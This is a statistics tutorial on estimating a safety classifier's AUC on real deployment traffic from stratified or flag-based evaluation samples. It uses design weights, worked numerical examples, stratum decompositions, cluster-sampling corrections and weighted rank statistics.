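# Estimating a safety classifier's AUC on deployment traffic from a stratified or non-random evaluation sample

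## AUC, deployment traffic and unequal sampling

A safety classifier is a model that scores a conversation between a person and an AI system. The score should be higher the more likely the conversation is to be harmful. AI companies run these classifiers on live traffic to catch, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes one from Google DeepMind. It is a probe, a small model whose input is the internal activations that the large language model already computes while processing a prompt. If the probe's score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system can intervene.

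A threshold can miss harmful conversations or flag benign ones, so it takes two numbers to describe how well it works. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of harmful conversations that score above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that do. Lowering the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. The AUC is 1 for a classifier that scores every harmful conversation above every benign one, and 0.5 for one that scores conversations at random.

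The area has another reading, and it is the one to keep in mind from here on. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives both: the AUC is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates, and it is also the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, write the second version down for a finite population. With N₁ harmful conversations, N₀ benign ones and scores s:

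AUC = (1 / N₁N₀) × Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1 if sᵢ > sⱼ, ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ, 0 otherwise ]

where i runs over the harmful conversations and j over the benign ones. Take two harmful conversations with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign ones with scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The 0.9 wins all three of its pairs; the 0.4 wins one, ties one and loses one. The AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

A classifier with a high AUC may still be unusable, because AUC averages performance over all false positive rates, including ones no company would tolerate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), every trained detector had an AUC above 0.96. But at a false positive rate of 1%, one method with an AUC of 0.975 caught 71% of harmful prompts on average, while another with an AUC of 0.962 caught 61%. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) add in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical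 Priorities* that AUC does not depend on whether scores work as probabilities or on how serious each kind of error is, because it measures only ranking.

### The population has to be fixed first

An AUC is calculated over a particular set of conversations. For someone running a classifier, the set that matters is the deployment population, meaning all the conversations the system handles in a stated period, counted in a stated unit. This population is finite, so if reviewers could label all of it, the AUC could be calculated exactly. They can't, so they have to estimate it. The estimate can be right or wrong only if the unit, the period and the meaning of "harmful" have been defined.

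The choice of unit, such as message, conversation or account, can change both the base rate (the harmful share of the population) and the AUC. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. If these signs are what the classifier should detect, the base rate is about seven times higher for users than for messages. An account that tries four hundred jailbreaks counts as one harmful account or four hundred harmful conversations. When conversations are the unit, the technique that account uses most may dominate the harmful class, which can change the AUC. Computing an AUC over accounts also requires a rule for combining each account's scores into one, such as taking the highest.

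In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit example of specifying the period that the traffic covers. They replay old ChatGPT conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They use about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding Temporary Chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, API traffic, the coding product and anything with a file attached, and they state that their rates best describe this filtered slice. The median misbehaviour rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the most variable categories, and changes to the system prompt complicate the comparison. These are rates of model misbehaviour rather than AUCs, but traffic that drifts this much has no single AUC unless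 the period is specified.

The definition of harm is the least stable of the three. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as it refines its taxonomies, the written guides to what counts as a sensitive conversation and a good reply. Clinicians who judged whether the model's replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When the definition changes, some conversations change class, which changes every pair they belong to. Pinterest, a social media company, defines a violation by the policy in effect on the day of measurement (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). This makes the target definite, though the policy itself may not be correct.

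### Inclusion probabilities and design weights

Harmful conversations are usually rare. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a simple random sample of 10,000 conversations contains one on average, which is too few to estimate an AUC. Evaluators therefore divide the traffic into groups, or strata, such as "flagged" and "not flagged", and label a much larger share of the strata where they expect to find harm. Williams and colleagues also suggest skewing the sample towards very rare failures, then correcting for the skew.

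The correction needs one number per conversation. Its inclusion probability, π, is the chance, fixed by the sampling plan, that it enters the labelled sample. Its design weight is w = 1/π, the number of conversations it stands for. When every member of the population had a known inclusion probability above zero, the result is a probability sample. Suppose a system handles 100,000 conversations in a week and its classifier flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label a random 500 of the flagged ones (π = 0.5, w = 2) and a random 990 of the rest (π = 0.01, w = 100). They find 200 harmful conversations in the first group and 2 in the second:

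- Unweighted base rate: (200 + 2) / 1,490 = 13.6%
- Weighted base rate: (200 × 2 + 2 × 100) / 100,000 = 0.6%

The weighted sum on top, Σwy with y = 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator of a total. Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, set out why it is unbiased under any sampling plan. A conversation enters the sample with probability π and contributes y/π when it does, so its expected contribution is exactly y. Dividing the total by the known population size N gives the Horvitz–Thompson mean. The Hájek mean divides by the sum of the weights instead:

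Horvitz–Thompson: (1/N) Σwy  Hájek: Σwy / Σw

The two estimators agree in the example because the weights add up to 100,000. They differ when the sample size is random, and only the Hájek form is available when N is unknown. This is usually the case for an AUC, because the system's logs give the total number of conversations but not how many are harmful. The Hájek form has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. The weighted AUC extends the same idea to pairs, counting each harmful-benign pair in proportion to the product of its two weights.

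### The base rate drops out, the mix does not

The difference in harmful share between a sample that is 13.6% harmful and traffic that is 0.6% harmful does not by itself make the sample's AUC wrong for the traffic. Copying every harmful conversation ten times would multiply both the number of pairs and the number of correctly ordered pairs by ten, so their ratio, the AUC, would stay the same. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains this in terms of the ROC curve. The true positive rate uses only the positive cases and the false positive rate uses only the negative ones, so changing the ratio of positive to negative cases changes neither rate.

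Most other measures change with the base rate. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful, is one example. A classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a half-harmful test set but 8% on traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared measures across six models while varying the base rate. The AUC stayed flat apart from small fluctuations at extremely low rates, while accuracy and the F-scores (which combine precision with the true positive rate) changed.

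The AUC from a test set can be assumed to carry over to deployment only if the harmful conversations in the set are a representative sample of the harmful conversations in traffic, and likewise for the benign ones. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that ROC curves mislead when classes contain subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting’s On the Application of ROC Analysis*, thought the criticism overstated. They pointed out that when an infection spreads, more people have the symptoms but the symptoms stay the same, so the ROC curve does too. But they conceded the point about subclasses, with an example that closely resembles safety classification. Mobile phone fraud has several kinds of fraudster, and legitimate customers include businesses, teenagers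 and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If one kind grows faster than the others in its class, the typical behaviour of that class changes, and the true and false positive rates can change too.

The arithmetic is simple. Split the harmful class into types a with shares pₐ and the benign class into types b with shares q_b, and let A(a,b) be the AUC for type a against type b. Then

AUC = Σₐ Σ_b pₐ q_b A(a,b)

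Every term in this formula includes the shares within each class, but the base rate does not appear. In the invented example below, 80% of harmful requests in deployment traffic are plain and 20% are disguised, while 2% of benign requests are borderline, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses. In the test set, 70% of harmful requests are disguised and half of benign requests are borderline.

| Harmful type | Benign type | AUC for this pairing | Share of pairs in traffic | Share of pairs in test set |
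|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Everyday | 0.99 | 78.4% | 15% |
| Plain | Borderline | 0.90 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Disguised | Everyday | 0.85 | 19.6% | 35% |
| Disguised | Borderline | 0.60 | 0.4% | 35% |
| **All pairs** | | | **AUC 0.96** | **AUC 0.79** |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Its AUC would be 0.99 on a third set where it only had to distinguish plain requests from small talk. A skewed set can therefore make the AUC too high or too low, and knowing that the set is "hard" or "adversarial" is not enough to determine the size of the error.

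Sampling by flag skews both classes. In the earlier example with 100,000 conversations, flagged ones make up 67% of the harmful class in traffic but 99% in the unweighted sample, which raises the AUC because the sample contains very few of the classifier's misses. Flagged conversations also make up 0.6% of the benign class in traffic but 23% in the sample, which lowers the AUC. These two effects don't necessarily cancel. If the scores were useless for ranking within the flagged and unflagged groups, the AUC would be 0.83 in the traffic and 0.88 in the unweighted sample.

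Unequal sampling distorts the AUC less when the strata are less related to the score. Wadekar and Reiter treated 116,761 respondents to a US drug-use survey as a population and drew 500 samples of 10,000 that over-represented some age groups. For a logistic regression predicting drug use, the average sensitivity was 0.426 unweighted and 0.478 weighted, against 0.477 in the population. The AUC barely changed, from 0.825 unweighted to 0.815 weighted, against 0.814 in the population. For a random forest, the weighted AUC (0.799) was further from the population value (0.812) than the unweighted AUC (0.807). That population value includes records the forest had trained on, which may explain some of the gap. A safety team that samples on the classifier's own flags skews its sample much more than sampling by age does.

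Safety probably differs from the infection case, where only the base rate changes. Van Amsterdam argues that the effect on AUC depends on the direction of cause. A disease produces its symptoms, so diagnostic models should keep their AUC when the disease becomes more common. In prognosis, the patient's features produce the outcome, and a different mix of patients changes the AUC. A harm label looks more like prognosis, because a reviewer bases it on the content of the conversation. Van Amsterdam's review of cardiovascular models found that the AUC of prognostic models varied more on retesting, but this is weak evidence because only 16 of the 1,170 retests involved diagnostic models. Diagnosis also has a known exception. *An information-oriented paradigm in evaluating accuracy and agreement in radiology* describes spectrum bias, where a sample with more disease also has more severe disease,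 which makes the test look better than it is.

Measurements on harmfulness scores are consistent with this. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.985 on test data resembling the training data, and the AUC did not change when only the base rate was altered. On prompts from other domains, three scoring methods had average AUCs of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75. A changed base rate could not have caused these drops, but a changed mix may not fully explain them either, because a new domain changes more than the proportions of familiar prompt types.

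### Three kinds of evaluation data

An evaluator's options for correcting the mix depend on where the conversations came from. Only a probability sample of traffic comes with design weights. Dobi and colleagues draw one at Pinterest every day. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, which ensures that even items with a risk score near zero can be selected. The risk score affects which items get labelled but is never used as the label. Because Pinterest's own code sets the selection probabilities, the team can weight each sampled item by the inverse of its probability. They estimate how much violating content users see rather than an AUC, but estimating an AUC would require only the same records plus the scores of the classifier under test.

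A composite set takes its harmful examples from red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, and its benign examples from real users. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For benign data, they set thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In December 2025 they also ran the final system on production traffic, where it flagged 0.05%. They report how many attacks got through. An AUC computed from such a set would be the probability that a red-team attack scores higher than an ordinary conversation. The production data could be a good sample of benign traffic, but the attacks have no inclusion probabilities because nobody drew them from a list.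 AUC does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on the mix of attacks, which is unknown. WildChat is a weaker stand-in for benign traffic than the production data, since its users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. The test data of Kramár and colleagues are also composite, pairing user traffic and difficult benign prompts with attacks, known jailbreaks and automated red-teaming.

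Some red-team sets and benchmarks have no link to traffic in either their positive or negative examples. One is the common evaluation set on which *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares four public safety classifiers. Such sets can rank classifiers on a shared task. A set's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says its "Production Benchmarks" were deliberately built around cases that existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

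Some evaluation files combine messages sampled in different ways. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset for testing what models understand about people from long conversation histories, has 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether they require memory, 373 found by searching the rest for messages that do, and 434 session openers used as controls. It uses only the first group to compute rates for traffic, because a pooled rate would describe neither the traffic nor the messages found by searching.

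A sample of prompts from real users can still misrepresent deployment traffic. Williams and colleagues compared their uniform sample of traffic with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", production prompts picked because they had previously led models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after a new release, predictions from the uniform sample got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the picked prompts. Nobody had recorded the picked prompts' probabilities of being selected. Weights for data like that have to be estimated afterwards with a model, and they are only as good as the model's assumptions.

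## The weighted AUC, step by step

The weighted AUC keeps the population formula but lets each labelled conversation stand for as many others as its design weight. A harmful conversation with weight 100 and a benign one with weight 1,000 stand for about 100,000 harmful-benign pairs in the deployment population, so their comparison should count 100,000 times. The estimator adds up the weights of the correctly ordered pairs, plus half the weights of the tied ones, and divides by the weight of all pairs:

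AUC_w = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ [ 1 if sᵢ > sⱼ, ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ, 0 otherwise ] / Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ

Here i indexes the labelled harmful conversations and j indexes the labelled benign ones. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula gives the ordinary AUC.

Iparragirre, Barrio and Arostegui published this form of the formula for survey data in 2023. They describe it as design-consistent, which means it approaches the population AUC as the sample grows. Like the Hájek mean, it is a ratio of two estimates, so it has a small bias in small samples.

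*Evaluating and comparing biomarkers with respect to the area under the receiver* (Huang, 2016) derives the same kind of estimator for two-phase medical studies. Researchers first record who has a disease in a large cohort, then pick some of its members for an expensive laboratory test. They often choose healthy controls who match the patients in age or sex, so the controls no longer resemble healthy people in general. In safety evaluation, the expensive step is labeling rather than scoring, so evaluators don't know a conversation's class when they sample it. A harmful and a benign conversation from the same stratum therefore have the same weight, whereas Huang's patients and controls can have different weights.

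In one of Huang's simulations, the test had a true AUC of 0.76 and a correlation of 0.5 with the matching variable. With 400 patients and 400 controls, the unweighted AUC averaged about 0.71, while the weighted AUC was off by less than 0.001. The unweighted analysis's 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUC 73% of the time with 100 people in each group, but only 18% of the time with 400, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

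### Only relative weights within a class matter

Suppose someone multiplies every harmful weight by the same constant c. Each term in the numerator contains exactly one harmful weight, and so does each term in the denominator. The c comes out of both sums and cancels. The same goes for a constant on all the benign weights, and the two constants can differ. Dividing each weight by its class total makes this explicit:

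AUC_w = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ vⱼ [ 1 if sᵢ > sⱼ, ½ if sᵢ = sⱼ, 0 otherwise ]

where uᵢ is conversation i's share of the total harmful weight and vⱼ is conversation j's share of the total benign weight.

A team that keeps all its labelled harmful conversations but only a random tenth of the benign ones doesn't need to multiply the benign weights by ten to estimate the AUC, because a constant factor applied to a whole class cancels out. Wadekar and Reiter describe a similar adjustment for a test set drawn at random from a larger labelled sample. They multiply each weight by the ratio of the full sample's size to the test set's. That factor is needed to estimate totals, but it doesn't change the AUC.

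A factor that applies to only part of a class does not cancel. If the team subsamples only the ordinary benign conversations and keeps all the borderline ones, it changes the mix of the benign class, and the weights have to correct for that.

When the number of conversations sampled is itself random, the realised sampling fraction can differ from the planned one. Suppose each of 2,000 flagged conversations has an independent 50% chance of selection, and 1,040 are selected. The planned weight is 2, but the realised fraction of 52% implies a weight of 1.92. Huang recommends using the realised fraction even though the planned probability is known. This makes the estimate more precise in large samples because it uses the stratum's full size as well as the sampled data.

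### A worked example

This example uses an invented system that handles one million conversations in a month. An old filter flags 2,000 of them. Another 98,000 concern borderline subjects such as drugs or network security, and the other 900,000 are ordinary. Reviewers label a random sample from each of these three strata. The classifier under test is newer than the filter and has only three possible scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

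| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Benign: low / middle / high | Harmful: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 891 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Borderline | 98,000 | 980 | 100 | 679 / 194 / 97 | 4 / 3 / 3 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 / 150 / 300 | 25 / 75 / 400 |

The sample has 510 harmful and 2,370 benign conversations, which makes 1,208,700 pairs. There is no need to go through them one at a time. Sorting gives the same answer:

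1. Sort the labelled conversations by score, lowest first.
2. Move up the list, keeping a running total of the benign weight so far.
3. At each distinct score, take the benign weight below it plus half the benign weight at it. Multiply this by the harmful weight at that score.
4. Add up these products and divide by the total harmful weight times the total benign weight.

| Score | Harmful weight | Benign weight | Benign weight below, plus half of ties | Product |
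|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 959,000 | 479,500 | 215,775,000 |
| Middle | 450 | 28,700 | 973,350 | 438,007,500 |
| High | 1,100 | 10,300 | 992,850 | 1,092,135,000 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **998,000** | | **1,745,917,500** |

For example, the first entry is 4 × 100 from the borderline stratum plus 25 × 2 from the flagged one. The weighted AUC is 1,745,917,500 / (2,000 × 998,000), or 0.875. The weights add up to one million, as they should, and the weighted base rate is 0.2%, although 18% of the labelled conversations are harmful.

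Sorting takes most of the computing time, and a laptop can sort millions of scores. Other pairwise statistics can be harder to compute. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) deals with limited memory and computing power by sampling the pairs. Sampling is unnecessary for the AUC because the running total already includes every benign conversation with a lower score.

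The free package *svyROC* (Iparragirre, Barrio and Arostegui, 2026) implements the estimator in the statistics language R. Its manual, *Estimation of the ROC Curve and the AUC for Complex Survey Data* (Iparragirre, 2026), documents the function `wauc`, whose main inputs are the labels, scores and weights. The manual describes the scores as estimated probabilities, but any score will work because the formula uses only their order. The function returns the AUC and the summed weights of each class, which should be 2,000 and 998,000 in the example. A wrong total usually means that someone attached the weights to the wrong stratum. Other functions in the package calculate confidence intervals.

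The package can also correct for optimism, the upward bias from testing a model on its training data, but only for logistic regression models. For a large neural classifier, it is simpler to keep the labelled sample out of training. The classifier is then fixed before the evaluation starts, so an evaluator can treat each conversation's score as a fixed property of that conversation. Wadekar and Reiter make the same assumption about their classifiers' predictions. It holds for a classifier already in deployment, but they admit that it is artificial when a different sample would have produced a different model.

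### A good answer from two large errors

Without weights, the AUC in the example is 0.859. This is so close to 0.875 that weighting may seem hardly worth the trouble. Weighting one class at a time shows otherwise:

| | Benign unweighted | Benign weighted |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful unweighted** | 0.859 | 0.963 |
| **Harmful weighted** | 0.751 | 0.875 |

As in the earlier example, over-sampling flagged conversations has two opposing effects on the unweighted AUC. Flagged conversations make up 21% of the labelled benign class but only 0.1% of benign traffic, which lowers the AUC. They make up 98% of the labelled harmful class but only half of harmful traffic, which raises it by a similar amount. The other half of harmful traffic consists of borderline conversations that the old filter missed, and the new classifier often gives them low scores too.

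The 0.963 estimate is the most worrying, because even a careful team could easily produce it. The team might measure false positives on a representative sample of traffic, then use unweighted harmful examples from a review queue that contains mostly flagged conversations. Here, correcting only the benign class gives a much less accurate estimate than correcting neither class.

How close 0.859 is to 0.875 also depends on how many conversations the reviewers labelled in each stratum, because those numbers can change the unweighted AUC even when the classifier and the traffic stay the same. Suppose they had labelled 100 ordinary conversations instead of 900, and found 99 with low scores and one with a middle score. The unweighted AUC would drop to 0.803, but the weighted AUC would stay at 0.875 because each of those 100 conversations would have a weight of 9,000. If they had instead labelled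 200 flagged conversations rather than 1,000, with the same proportions at each score, the unweighted AUC would rise to 0.898.

The unweighted ROC curve can be badly wrong even when the area under it is nearly right. The weighted rates use the same totals as before. The true positive rate is the share of the positives' total weight at or above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the same share for the negatives.

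| Threshold | True positive rate, unweighted | True positive rate, weighted | False positive rate, unweighted | False positive rate, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 79% | 55% | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| Middle or high | 94% | 78% | 31.6% | 3.9% |

At the higher threshold, the unweighted estimates are that the classifier catches four-fifths of the harmful traffic and flags a sixth of the benign traffic. With weighting, these estimates fall to just over half and 1%. The two sets of estimates would lead to quite different deployment decisions, though their AUCs differ by less than 0.02. The area under straight lines joining the weighted points is again 0.875.

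Tsujimoto and Cai (2026), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for Complex Survey Data*, develop the theory for this weighted curve. They divide each class's weights by that class's total, so a constant factor cancels. In their simulations, they split a population into five strata, with AUCs from 0.95 in the smallest to 0.7 and 0.6 in the two largest, and drew equal numbers from each. The unweighted curve was off by nearly 30% at its left end, the region of low false positive rates that a safety team cares about most, while the weighted curve was never off by more than 0.5%.

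The bias can also distort a comparison between two classifiers, because it may not affect both equally. Huang tested this with pairs of markers that had the same true AUC of 0.76. When both markers had the same distribution and the same correlation with the matching variable, the difference between their unweighted AUCs was about zero. When the correlations were 0.5 and 0.1, the more strongly correlated marker's unweighted AUC was about 0.04 lower. With 400 patients and 400 controls, a standard test for a difference at the 5% level gave a false positive about 62% of the time in that case.

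Safety evaluations are prone to this problem. If reviewers choose conversations using the old classifier's flags, the old classifier's scores will usually be more closely related to the strata than the new one's. An unweighted comparison is then unfair to one of the classifiers, depending on the design. In *Estimation of ROC Curve with Complex Survey Data* (2018), a dissertation on the weighted AUC, Yao warns of serious bias from ignoring the weights when selection probabilities are related to the quantity under study, as they are when reviewers sample on flags.

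### Splitting the AUC into pairs of strata

The formula for types of conversation in the previous section also works for strata. Let P_g be stratum g's share of the harmful weight and Q_h stratum h's share of the benign weight, and let A(g,h) be the AUC for harmful conversations from g against benign ones from h. Then

AUC_w = Σ_g Σ_h P_g Q_h A(g,h)

In the example, harmful conversations come from two strata and benign ones from three, which makes six combinations.

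| Harmful from | Benign from | AUC for this pairing | Share of pairs in traffic | Share of pairs in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | Ordinary | 0.797 | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Borderline | Borderline | 0.665 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Borderline | Flagged | 0.305 | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Flagged | Ordinary | 0.974 | 45.1% | 37.2% |
| Flagged | Borderline | 0.898 | 4.9% | 40.1% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 0.600 | 0.05% | 20.7% |

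The design weights are constant within each stratum, so weighting doesn't change the values in the middle column, only how much each row counts toward the average. That average is 0.875 with the traffic shares and 0.859 with the sample shares.

Averaging the AUCs from each stratum doesn't give the AUC on traffic, because it leaves out every harmful-benign pair whose members are in different strata. These make up about 95% of the pairs in traffic. In 90% of all harmful-benign pairs, the benign member is ordinary, and the classifier ranks most of these correctly. In the example, the AUC is 0.665 within the borderline stratum and 0.600 within the flagged one. The ordinary stratum has no AUC, since reviewers found nothing harmful in it. The plain average is 0.63, and weighting the strata by size gives 0.66. No choice of weights can raise the average above 0.665, which is still far below 0.875.

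The stratum AUCs are still useful. If reviewers work through the flagged conversations in order of score, 0.600 is the right measure of how well the classifier orders their queue, and it suggests that the new scores don't help them much. Huang notes that matching on a variable doesn't invalidate estimates of accuracy within its strata. Only the estimate of accuracy over the whole population needs weights.

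The classifier's AUC is 0.125 short of a perfect 1, and the first row of the table accounts for 0.092 of that, or almost three-quarters. Improving the scores of harmful borderline conversations would therefore raise the AUC far more than improving the order within the flagged queue, even though the flagged queue supplied 500 of the 510 labelled harmful conversations.

That first row is based on only ten harmful conversations, each with a weight of 100. If one of the four with low scores had scored high instead, the weighted AUC would have been 0.900. The result is even more sensitive to the ordinary stratum. If the 900 conversations sampled there had included one harmful conversation with a low score, it would have had a weight of 1,000, and the AUC would have been 0.743. Weighting removes the bias caused by the sampling plan, but a few heavily weighted conversations can then determine the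 result.

### When the product of two weights is wrong

A pair contributes to the estimate only if both its members enter the sample, which happens with the joint inclusion probability πᵢⱼ. Just as a single conversation needs the weight 1/πᵢ, a pair needs the weight 1/πᵢⱼ for the total over pairs to be unbiased, as *Doing well with less!* also states. The product wᵢwⱼ equals this weight if the two draws are independent, because then πᵢⱼ = πᵢπⱼ. Otherwise, the product is an approximation.

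Draws from different strata are normally independent. Within a stratum, sampling without replacement makes them slightly dependent, because each conversation drawn leaves one fewer place for the others. If reviewers draw n conversations from N, the joint probability of drawing any given pair is n(n−1) / [N(N−1)], a standard result that appears in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018), while the product of the separate probabilities is n²/N². For the borderline stratum, with 980 drawn from 98,000, the weight based on the product is 0.1% too small. Correcting it would change the AUC in the example by about 0.00001. The approximation is poor only for very small samples. If reviewers draw just two conversations from a large stratum, the product gives that pair half the weight it should have.

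Cluster sampling causes larger errors, and in the opposite direction. Suppose a team independently picks each account with a probability of 1% and labels every conversation from the accounts it picks. Two conversations from different accounts are both sampled with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, so the product weight of 10,000 is right. Two conversations from the same account are both sampled whenever that account is picked, which has a probability of 0.01. Their pair should have a weight of 100, but the product weight is still 10,000.

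*Statistics on pairs* (Lumley, 2017) compares two ways of putting weights into a rank statistic. One starts from pairs and uses joint probabilities. The other starts from ranks, where each term involves a single observation and needs only that observation's weight. The two versions are equivalent for the whole population but not in a sample. Expanding the rank version in a sample gives the pair version with product weights, which makes pairs from within one cluster count for more than pairs from different clusters. Lumley describes both versions as consistent and leaves open which is better.

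Yao, Li and Graubard (2015) built an AUC estimator on joint probabilities, and Iparragirre and colleagues mention it as an alternative to their own. It has the same form as the weighted AUC, with 1/πᵢⱼ in place of wᵢwⱼ. Whether the difference matters depends mainly on how many clusters the team samples. Take M clusters that all have the same size and the same mix of harmful and benign conversations, and suppose a team draws m of them at random and labels everything in them. In the population, 1/M of the harmful-benign pairs lie within a single cluster. Under product weights their share is 1/m. Now let the AUC be 0.70 for pairs within a cluster and 0.90 for pairs across clusters:

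| Clusters in population | Clusters sampled | Population AUC | Average estimate with product weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 accounts | 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 500 business customers | 5 | 0.900 | 0.860 |

With a thousand accounts the error is a negligible 0.0002, but with five business customers it is 0.04. The two AUCs could plausibly differ this much when one customer's conversations all concern the same specialised subject, making harmful and benign ones hard to tell apart.

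Product weights can cause this kind of error only in clusters that contain both harmful and benign conversations. They cause none for an account that sends only attacks, however many it sends, or for a cluster of near-identical prompts from one attack template, because neither contains a harmful-benign pair. Such clusters still make the estimate less precise than the same number of independent conversations would.

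Product weights seem to have done little harm in the simulations by Iparragirre and colleagues, which used them throughout and drew as few as ten of the population's 100 clusters. The confidence intervals from the two best methods contained the population AUC about as often as they should, which a large bias would have prevented. But the setting was fairly mild, because the variables that determined the sampling design were only weakly correlated (0.15 within each class) with the variables behind the score.

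Joint probabilities also matter when one conversation's membership in a group depends on another conversation's label. *Bayesian Pairwise Estimation Under Dependent Informative Sampling* (2017) gives an example from a US survey of drug use and health, in which an analysis is restricted to people whose spouse reports a certain behaviour. The analyst learns about the behaviour only if the spouse is also in the sample, and a person's own weight doesn't account for that. A similar case in safety would be an AUC over benign conversations from accounts that have also sent an attack. A benign conversation can be included only if reviewers have also sampled and labelled one of that account's attacks. Ordinary design weights are then wrong, and having many accounts does not by itself reduce the errors.

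Users of public surveys often have no choice in the matter. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation Under Complex Sampling* (2018), survey organisations rarely calculate joint probabilities and publish them even less often. A company that samples its own traffic is in a better position, because its own code determines them. If the code picks an account with probability p and then draws k of its K conversations at random, the joint probability for two conversations from that account is

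πᵢⱼ = p × k(k−1) / K(K−1)

If the code picks accounts independently, the product of the inclusion probabilities for two conversations from different accounts is exactly their joint probability. A team can calculate the AUC with the products and again with the joint probabilities to see whether the difference is large enough to matter. This does not work if the design takes only one conversation from each account, because same-account pairs then have a joint probability of zero and weighting cannot account for them. With 100,000 accounts of similar size and mix, about one pair in 100,000 would come from the same account, so leaving these pairs out would change the AUC by at most 0.00001.

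## Weighted rank tests and rank correlations

An evaluator can compute the weighted AUC by comparing pairs of conversations, or from the average ranks of harmful and benign conversations when the whole population is sorted by score. Survey statisticians have developed rank-based tests, correlations and software. Some of the resulting statistics are the AUC in another form, while others, unlike the AUC, depend on the base rate.

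### The AUC as a difference between mean ranks

Give each conversation a rank between 0 and 1: the share of the population that scores lower, plus half the share with the same score, counting the conversation itself. This is called a midrank. Let p be the base rate and A the AUC. Harmful conversations make up a share p of the population, and on average each of them beats half of that group, since one member's win is another's loss. Each also beats a share A of the benign conversations on average. The same reasoning works for the benign class:

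Mean harmful rank = p/2 + (1 − p)A
Mean benign rank = (1 − p)/2 + p(1 − A)
Difference = A − ½

The smallest possible population, one harmful conversation scoring above one benign one, gives a quick check. Their ranks are ¾ and ¼, so the difference is ½, and adding the constant ½ gives the correct AUC of 1. *Statistics on pairs* instead gives the constant as (N₀ − N₁) / 2(N₀ + N₁), which is zero when the classes are the same size and would make the AUC in this example ½. The right constant is ½ whatever the class sizes. Dey and Zipunnikov (2019) corrected the slip in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*.

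In a weighted sample, shares of the total weight replace shares of the population, and the algebra goes through unchanged. The worked example from the previous section, with its three possible scores, gives these ranks:

| Score | Total weight | Weighted midrank | Share of harmful weight | Share of benign weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 959,450 | 0.480 | 22.5% | 96.1% |
| Middle | 29,150 | 0.974 | 22.5% | 2.9% |
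| High | 11,400 | 0.994 | 55.0% | 1.0% |

The mean rank is 0.874 for harmful conversations and 0.499 for benign ones. The weighted AUC is 0.5 plus the difference of 0.375, or 0.875, as before. The Wilcoxon rank-sum (Mann–Whitney) test uses this difference in mean ranks to check whether two groups differ, so a weighted Wilcoxon statistic and a weighted AUC give the same information. When harm is rare, the mean harmful rank is almost equal to the AUC.

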